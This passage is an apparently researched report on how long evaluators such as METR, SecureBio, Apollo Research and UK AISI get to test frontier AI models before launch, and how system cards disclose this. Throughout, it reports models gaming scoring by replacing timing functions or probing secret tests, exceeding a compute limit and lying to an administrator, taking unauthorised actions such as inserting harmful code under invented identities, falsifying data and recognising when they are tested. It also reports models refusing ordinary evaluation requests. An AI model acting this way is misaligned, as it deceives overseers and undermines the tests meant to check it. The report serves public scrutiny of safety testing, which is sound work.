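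METR had less evidence when it looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It examined the reasoning from 81 runs, 11 of them by the early checkpoint, and hopes to do so for all its main runs in future. The copy of the model that displayed its reasoning came without "zero data retention", a guarantee that the developer keeps no record of what the tester sends. This may be why METR ran only some of its tests on that copy, since private tasks sent to a developer could end up in the next model's training data.

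Sometimes evaluators report on a version that isn't final. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI says in the o3 and o4-mini system card that it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR's 15 days of work covered "earlier checkpoints". OpenAI also shared some of its internal results with METR and helped METR interpret its own results.

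METR still detected cheating by o3 in about 1% of attempts across all tasks. In one task, which asked the model to make a computing operation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, sometimes by replacing the timing function so that the program would record an implausibly short time. METR saw no sign in the outputs that o3 was hiding its abilities, but outputs alone might not reveal this. Access to the model's reasoning would probably have helped more than another week of the same tests.

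The same system card has results from two other private evaluators, but doesn't state how long either had. Apollo Research limited one of the models to 100 computing credits for a job that needed more, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later lied about it to an administrator. Pattern Labs, a security firm, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. It solved 23, but none of the four hardest. Readers can't judge whether o3 might have solved those four with more work on prompts and tools, because they don't know how many days Pattern Labs had.

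### What evaluators leave unfinished

A short test is much better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, since the model may fail only because the evaluator used the wrong prompts or tools.

METR's evaluations of o1-preview and o1-mini ended on 9 September 2024, three days before the launch. METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. Small changes to the software around the models had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR could have fixed some of these failures and tested the models again.

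SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, enough time for standard tests and some conversation. It ran the newer of two checkpoints at least ten times through its Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work. The model averaged 52%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Three biologists with doctorates also questioned the two checkpoints by hand for about 22 hours in total. They found that they could sometimes weaken the model's refusals by presenting a request as harmless, but SecureBio didn't systematically test the safeguards against a determined attacker, so it remained uncertain how well they would hold up.

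The model's refusals also limited SecureBio's testing, and more time would not have fixed this. OpenAI had switched off the filters that screen biology requests, but the model itself still refused many of them. On a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Some responses contained a refusal followed by part of the answer, which made the scores harder to interpret.

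For GPT-5.6 Sol two months later, OpenAI also provided the "railfree" version, which has no learned habit of refusing. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA. The normal launch candidate refused, while the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested, though its method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

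SecureBio tested Sol's biology safeguards only after the limited release on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models on the same test. OpenAI says it put the GPT-5.6 models through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general availability. *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying it was still testing during the preview. A staged release can therefore give outsiders extra time before most customers get a model. But "extensive" may refer to the number of tests or people as much as the number of days, and trusted organisations were already using Sol during this time.

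The most clearly documented shortfall is in the time SecureBio had to assess GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio then received only four days, according to the disclosure that NPR reported. It pointed out that at least 20 business days are often necessary according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations.

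OpenAI says Astra is a significant step up in cyber ability and can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. SecureBio tests biology, so its four days don't show how long anyone spent testing those cyber abilities, and OpenAI also describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing for Astra. Still, if a developer can't keep to five days for a model it considers this powerful, evaluators can't rely much on the time they are promised.

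Despite unusually good access, METR considered none of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. Counting it as failure, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

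In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so it could perhaps have rewritten them and run the tests again. This would have taken more time, but METR doesn't say when the evaluation took place, how long it lasted, or whether a deadline prevented further testing. METR relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research may well be right, but it rests less on METR's own measurements than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

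### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

According to miclchen, Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February, 12 calendar days after Apollo first got access, with eight full working days in between.

The system card doesn't state how long Apollo's access lasted, but Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the 12 days. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", so it decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage, and Anthropic released the model without one.

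Apollo's twelve days with Opus 4.6 were more than many other evaluators had when they produced results. A few months earlier, Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which miclchen quotes Anthropic as calling "fairly short notice". The obstacle with Opus 4.6 was that Apollo needed experiments it didn't yet have.

Tests for deception are especially likely to need replacing. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models have started to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The evaluator then has to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave outside the test. If a model recognises an old test, its good behaviour is weak evidence, and repeating the test doesn't help much.

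Declining to give an assessment was more informative than publishing a reassuring result from tests that Apollo thought inadequate, but it left the public without a formal finding from one of the few groups that specialise in studying deception. Apollo could perhaps have published its preliminary observations with a warning, much as METR did with o1-preview, though readers might have remembered the result and forgotten the warning. Apollo avoided that risk by declining, but a reader who sees its name in the system card could still assume that it had approved the model.

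Other outside work on Opus 4.6 came too late to affect the launch. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February, six days after the release, and then a revised one that it received on 3 March. METR was checking Anthropic's argument about the model, a different task from the experiments Apollo had in mind. A review like this can still improve the next risk report.

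### Why evaluators accept short windows

By July 2026, some testers had told Axios that they had far less time to study models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article gives no names or dates for these cases, so they can't be included in the table. SecureBio's experience with Astra two months later fits the complaint. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects the problem to get worse.

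Evaluators often can't make full use of these days. According to Axios, they frequently share a single access point with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can run through it. They soon reach the limit and can't complete large or thorough tests before the launch. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task, so one attempt at all 170 tasks could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. With tests of that size, a group sharing a limited connection might spend most of its week waiting.

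Money also limits what evaluators can test, however long they have with a model. Larger tests use more computing power, and the hardest ones may need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

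Chan thinks evaluators face short windows, limited access and expensive tests because companies share their private models voluntarily, which means evaluators have to keep the companies' goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If an evaluator refuses a five-day window, the company can launch anyway, and the evaluator may learn nothing about the model until its release. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to accept terms they think are inadequate.

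Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that employees must supervise a longer evaluation, that it can interfere with a release schedule, and that outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. They think other industries have mostly solved these problems, for instance by appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators. Standard terms would also save time the two sides now spend negotiating. These remedies would be cheap for companies that spend billions of dollars on models, so the cost of supervision alone doesn't explain a four-day window, and the launch schedule probably matters more.

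Dependence on goodwill could also affect what evaluators publish, though the evidence for this is weak. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its work but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Both groups have published unwelcome findings. METR reported Sol's record rate of cheating, and SecureBio reported Sol's refusal score of 66% in a summary where it also thanked OpenAI for the chance to test the model. Outsiders can't see whether an evaluator has softened its wording or dropped a demand for more time in order to be invited back.

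Evaluators have some leverage through disclosure. SecureBio has committed to publishing the access window for each assessment and explaining how any lack of access or time probably affected its judgment of the risk. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. Disclosure doesn't oblige OpenAI to provide all the time it promised, but it lets the public know if OpenAI promises five days and gives four.

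## Time given to government institutes

Government institutes have also depended on developers' consent to test unreleased models, although governments have more power over AI companies than METR or SecureBio do. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Later that year, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Anthropic has since published how long several government tests of its models took, ranging from three working days to eight days.

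### What the agreements provide

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover tests before and after a model's release, as well as research. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports.

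Developers often give CAISI a model with reduced safeguards or none, so refusals should interfere less with its tests than they did with SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. Specialists from other agencies can join CAISI's tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where staff can presumably compare a model's answers with secret information.

In its announcement, NIST mentions no minimum number of days for testing and no power to delay a launch. The stated aims are to share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and keep the government informed about what AI can do. The announcement came a month before the US executive order of June 2026, so it describes only the position until then.

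By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024. At this rate, the institute's workload may be part of the reason a test lasts one week, along with the developer's launch date.

UK AISI has had unusually deep access to some of Anthropic's systems. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Work like this can continue from one model to the next, so an institute may spend more time testing a company's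 safeguards than the days it spends on a single launch.

The developer decides what to do with the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a summary by UK AISI, and Anthropic promised both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's capabilities. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards the model needed.

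### The documented windows

In the table, a dash means that the source in the last column gives no clear answer.

| Model and release | Institute | What it tested | Time | Version | Limits the institute stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Misalignment | Access from 22 September | Early snapshot | — | miclchen; Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) |
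| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Sabotage of AI safety research | 8 days from 13 November | Early snapshot | Few scenarios; no other routes to harm; model may recognise tests | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | Help with biological threats | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red teaming | — | — | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Sabotage of AI safety research | 3 working days | Early snapshot | As for Opus 4.5; could also miss very rare sabotage | Anthropic |
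| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | Help with biological threats | One week | — | — | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | Cyber attacks | One week | — | — | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AISI | Nothing before release | None | None | — | Ticong |

A model with no row may still have been tested, and a figure for it may have been published. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has sections on cyber tests by both institutes. UK AISI also tested Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that the institute tried Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institutes may also have worked on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

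The figures for UK AISI are hard to compare because they measure different things. The only figure for Sonnet 4.5 is an access date, a Monday one week before the launch, which left at most five working days. miclchen cites a paper that puts the institute's time at less than a week. Anthropic acknowledged the "very rapid turnaround".

UK AISI said it tested Opus 4.5 for eight days but didn't say whether these were working days. The tests began on a Thursday, so eight working days would have lasted until the launch on a Monday. Eight calendar days, including six working days, is more likely. In that case, UK AISI spent half as long on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.5.

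The three days with Opus 4.6 cover only the tests for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend. Between them, the two institutes also assessed the safeguards meant to stop people using the model to make weapons, but Anthropic's summary of this work doesn't include its length. CAISI's two one-week tests of Opus 4.6 are undated, so they may have taken place in the same week.

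### How UK AISI used its days

Anthropic let UK AISI choose which behaviour to study. For both Opus models, the institute examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as an agent inside an AI company. It built its tests on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one AI model runs test conversations with another. With Opus 4.5, it also checked whether its simulations were convincing. On harmless tasks, models struggled to tell the simulations from records of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

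UK AISI saw no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but it had tested early snapshots, so the finding had to be checked for the released versions. Anthropic compared the Opus 4.5 snapshot with the final model, which refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often. It saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to apply to the final model, though how long this check took is unclear.

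The institute could do a lot in three days because much of the work was ready, though it didn't simply repeat the old tests. In November, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 26.5% of interactions without reasoning and 36.3% with it. In the tests of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11.4%. Sonnet 4.5 had been released in September, so the difference probably came from changes to the scenarios or settings. UK AISI had ten weeks between the two Opus launches to make such changes, and neither figure for the length of its testing includes that time.

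The results for Opus 4.6 also show why a few more days might not have settled the question. A model that rarely mentions being evaluated may still be able to identify a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% expected from guessing. When shown a single test conversation, it identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, about three times as often as the older models.

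UK AISI warned that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The institute had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other ways the model could cause harm. Extra days would have let it try more scenarios, but the model might have recognised many of those as tests too.

Apollo Research had a similar problem with the same model and declined to give a formal assessment. UK AISI's decision to publish was reasonable because it had run three models through the same tests, and some of the differences between them are useful even if the models suspected they were being tested. For example, Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, while Opus 4.5 refused 60%. The finding of no sabotage is much weaker evidence, since the model may have known it was being tested.

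### CAISI's tests and classified knowledge

CAISI spent its one week with Opus 4.5 assessing whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and new, creative ideas for biological threats. It tested similar abilities in Opus 4.6 with help from other parts of the US government. Anthropic said that red teaming of Opus 4.5 by various outsiders showed some increase in risk, but not enough to require more protection. It did not publish CAISI's own biology findings for either model.

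Biology red teaming takes longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran it for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot, in a version without safety training. It then used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. CAISI's biologists may have worked with the earlier version too. Testing an earlier snapshot is a sensible way to gain time, but it works only if the automated tests would detect an important new skill that appeared late in training.

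In one week of cyber tests on Opus 4.6, CAISI had the model attempt hundreds of challenges on its own and help human experts with real tasks. This work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software, which CAISI planned to report to its maintainers.

CAISI probably used too few tokens to find the limit of the model's ability. It used tens of millions, and if that was the total, each challenge got fewer than half a million on average. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million for a single attempt at a task. Models generally do better when they can reason for longer, so a larger token budget might have raised CAISI's results without adding a day to the test.

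Government testers have their clearest advantage on subjects where the important facts are secret. Since February 2024, Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, to test for nuclear and radiological risks instead of running its own tests. The agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, which doesn't publish the results. Anthropic also says its understanding of who might seek biological weapons and what help they would need is limited, partly because some information is restricted. A private evaluator without security clearance would have the same problem, even with several months to work on it.

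Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the nuclear tests are thorough. It also means the developer may learn that a model did badly without learning exactly why, which could make the problem slower to fix.

### Work that still takes time

Governments can prepare more of their tests in advance, or have someone else run them. In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, agreed to develop tests with the US institute. Developers can choose to have Scale run these tests on their models once, and to share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities. The arrangement suits subjects such as mathematics and coding better than classified ones, and it doesn't solve the problem of models that detect when they are being tested.

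Even with a finished test, some steps have to wait for others. *Best Practice*, a 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes the sequence for automated tests. Evaluators first try a few tasks by hand to see how the model behaves. They then adjust the prompts and settings on a larger set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the rest for the final score. Before the full run, they do small trial runs to catch bugs. They also read transcripts, especially of failures, and may have to rerun tests affected by a bug.

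Evaluators short on time may adjust the prompts and report the score on the same tasks. The document describes this as one of the most common and serious mistakes, because the prompts may then suit those particular tasks and make the model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by holding back some tasks for the final score, but that score is then less precise. If they hold back only 25 of 100 tasks and the model solves about half of those, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, so they could easily miss a real difference of that size between two models. More tasks would help, but somebody has to write them before the model arrives.

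The network sets no minimum testing period. Its guidance also leaves out red teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of the government work on the two Opus models. It covers agents only briefly, although many of the same practices apply to them. The guidance therefore mainly covers the quickest kind of testing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

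The network also doesn't say which steps evaluators should put first when they can't do everything. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, France's institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first establish what decision the result will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light tests to see whether a closer look is worthwhile. This is good advice for a three-day test, but an institute with no say over the launch can't follow it alone, because the developer would have to state in advance which results would make it delay the launch.

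### The model UK AISI did not get

According to Ticong, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with companies, including Anthropic. Neither side disclosed whether the institute would get the model later.

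The results of UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 are a likelier explanation for the refusal than the limits on who can use Mythos 5.1. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. Only selected US organisations can use Mythos 5.1, because it can do sensitive cyber and biology work that criminals could misuse, but Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction after a US government review and UK AISI still tested it.

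UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. The company may have withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, but Ticong reports no explanation from it.

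The refusal matters more because Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, and UK AISI had no chance to check this before customers got the new model. In Anthropic's own simulations, the new model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80%, though the company warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave on the open internet.

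## What system cards disclose about testing time

The public learned from a newspaper that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. Usually the public depends on the developer's system card to learn who tested a model before its release and, sometimes, for how long. The developer decides what goes in the card and normally publishes it on launch day. Google and xAI often call theirs model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes such cards as a source of essential information on a model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance, and refers readers to a separate technical report for more detail.

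System cards are the main source for testing times because few other documents contain them. Evaluators often work under non-disclosure agreements, and only the developer knows when every tester received the model.

Developers also keep editing their cards after launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. In one revision, it corrected the model's health scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted. In another, it stressed that a lack of observed failures doesn't show the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic changed its Opus 4.6 card three times within two weeks of the launch, once to lower a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Developers can also use such revisions to add the dates of outside tests.

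### From GPT-4's card to 200 pages

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of developers' safety documents, places GPT-4's card in an early phase of reporting, when the case for safety relied heavily on vivid examples of risk and accounts of the company's response. One such example is the chemical compound that arrived at a tester's home. Anthropic and Meta put more weight on danger thresholds, scorecards, outside evaluations and the steps for approving a release in their documents for Claude 4 and Muse Spark, a Meta model from April 2026.

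The cards also grew as developers tested for more things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) noted the industry's first comprehensive alignment assessment, which took up 30 pages and came with additional tests by Apollo Research. By February 2026, the whole card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 212 pages, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026).

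Most of the extra pages describe what the model did in tests rather than how the tests were arranged. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one model, has a table of contents that runs to page 210. About 40 of those pages report general capabilities such as coding and office work, and 27 cover the model's welfare. Outside tests of the model's autonomy, including METR's, take up about two pages. GPT-4's card at least gave one figure for the whole effort, the often-quoted six months.

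### How the cards compare

OpenAI and Anthropic name most of their outside testers and sometimes say how long a test lasted. The table compares the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 because both cover work by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan; four red-teaming firms unnamed | UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research, among others |
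| How long? | Apollo: three days; UK AISI: "limited" time | UK AISI: three working days; CAISI: one week per test |
| On what dates? | None in the sections on the five named testers | Apollo's first access: 24 January |
| Which version? | Apollo: near-final; SecureBio: several pre-release versions | UK AISI: early snapshot; Apollo: two checkpoints |
| What limits did testers report? | Apollo: weak evidence; UK AISI: some tests not completed | UK AISI: few scenarios; Apollo: no time for new experiments |
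| Whose words? | OpenAI's summaries | Includes a summary by UK AISI |

Neither card gives enough information to work out both the access window and the working period for any of these testers. Apollo worked with Astra for three days, but the card omits the dates, so the testing could have taken place a month before the launch or in the final week. For Opus 4.6, the card gives Apollo's start date, which implies an access window of 12 days, but not the number of days Apollo worked.

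In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says that results come from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise, so an outsider can assume that a result applies to the released model and check for exceptions. The company also says that it ran most of the tests itself, and that outside evaluators may receive a version of the model with training to avoid harm, a version without it, or both.

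Google spreads the same information over more documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. The safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers weapons, cyber attacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment.

Google discloses less about who did the outside testing. In a discussion of Gemini 3 on thezvi's blog, one writer complained that Google did not name the testing institutions, and argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. The AI Agent Index found that Google also mentions red teaming of the Gemini app by "external raters" without identifying them, so readers cannot ask them how many days they had.

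xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) arranges its results by risk, first covering malicious use and loss of control, then dangerous abilities in weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. This suits readers who want to know what the model might do. To show testing time as well, a card arranged this way would need to give the time for each test separately, because different people may have run the tests at different times.

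Missing dates are part of a wider problem with how developers report tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and developers' own documents. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Outside testers can therefore get a different score from the developer's, if they have time to run the test.

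### Cards that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but the card had not appeared a week later. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

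When the card did come out, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it meagre. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. According to Fortune, Bankston worried that this could leave specialised versions, such as one tuned for cybersecurity, without their own published results. His concern was reasonable, because further training can change a model's behaviour. Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same period, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

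OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". That may justify running fewer tests, but it is a weak reason to publish none of the results, because readers then have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the model didn't need closer study. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its system card until August.

All these companies now publish cards for their main models. OpenAI released Astra's card on launch day and later added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list, gives a single date when each card was "published or updated", so an update replaces the original date. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and the list gives 13 October for its card. The list doesn't show whether Google first published that card at the launch or two weeks later.

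When a system card is published after the model's release, customers have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the test results, and outside experts can't point out a gap in the testing until the model is already in use. The tests themselves may still have been finished on time.

### What evaluators may publish

SecureBio's work on Astra shows why it matters whether evaluators can publish for themselves. OpenAI reports SecureBio's scores in some detail, including 57.8% on its virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen, but doesn't mention in those passages that SecureBio got a day less than promised. SecureBio made that public in its own disclosure.

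METR has less freedom in at least some of its work, since OpenAI's staff had to approve the text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer has good reasons to review a report before publication, as it might reveal a way around the safeguards or details of an unreleased product. Once the model is on sale, those reasons hardly apply to the number of days an evaluator had to test it. An evaluator could therefore let the developer review its technical findings and still insist on publishing the dates of its testing.

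System cards are also more useful when they include the testers' own words, because readers can see whose judgment they are reading. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes UK AISI's first-person judgment that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. When a developer paraphrases the testers, readers can't tell what it left out, although OpenAI's summaries for Astra do include some unwelcome caveats.

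### Why a listed test may not be enough

The most important of those caveats comes from Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness that it was being tested. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

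UK AISI also reported unfinished work on Astra. It measured abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, such as solving hard mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, but did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitoring. In a separate test of simulated cyber attacks, Astra attacked outside targets, and UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out to learn whether it did so only because it suspected the targets were fake.

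OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's final safeguards and that its outside red teaming confirmed the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked is slightly too strong, because outside red-teamers had also tested it. But they were working for OpenAI, and UK AISI, which is independent, had no chance to check their result.

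A system card can describe every test accurately and still give readers the wrong impression. To judge whether a test was sufficient, readers need to know what the tester planned to do, what it had to drop, and whether it considers the result strong enough to support the release.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card.

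Some of the events of 2025 would be harder to repeat under the law. A developer misses the deadline if a model's card is still "forthcoming" at launch. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer can't exempt a model above that limit by saying it isn't a frontier model.

SB 53 does not require developers to state how long anyone tested the model. A regulator might argue that the "extent" of outside involvement includes the number of days, but a developer could satisfy the wording by listing the evaluators and the subjects they tested. The law explicitly requires only the last of the dates needed to work out an access window, the release date.

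Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also wouldn't require companies to disclose testing times. It would require a system card at deployment that summarises the tests, their results and the safeguards. Companies could remove trade secrets and other sensitive information if they briefly identified and justified each omission, but they could leave out testing times without justification.

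This is a missed opportunity, because California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that it lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. Testing dates would be among the easiest evidence to provide. If California required them, other states could follow, since New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

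### The dates a card would need

To disclose testing time, a system card would need to include four dates and one count of days for each outside tester. METR's published log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes almost all of these.

| What the card would state | What it is for | METR and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| First access to any version | Start of the access window | 4 November 2025 |
| First access to the version released | Time with the final model | 7 November |
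| Days spent running and analysing tests | Working period | No exact count |
| Delivery of results to the developer | Time left to act on them | 14 November |
| Release | End of the access window | 19 November |

A reader can calculate from these dates that testers had access for 15 days, 12 of them with the final checkpoint, and that the preliminary report came five days before the launch. The working period needs its own entry because the first and last days of testing don't show how much time was lost to weekends, faults or waiting for access. For a staged release, the card would also need the date of each stage. Otherwise a tester who started after the first customers received the model could appear to have tested it before release.

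## Whether the time has shortened, and why

Few system cards include such dates, so any claim that testing periods have shrunk is based on only a handful of cases. The fairest check is to follow one evaluator across several models and count its time the same way for each. By this measure, METR's time rose and fell between 2024 and late 2025 without a clear trend. UK AISI and SecureBio each had less time with the latest model for which a figure exists than with the one before.

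### The same evaluators over time

METR has the longest series of tests with published lengths, all but one of them on OpenAI models. The figures below come from dates miclchen collected and from METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A dash marks an unpublished figure.

| Model and release | Access window | First access to end of testing or first results |
|---|---|---|
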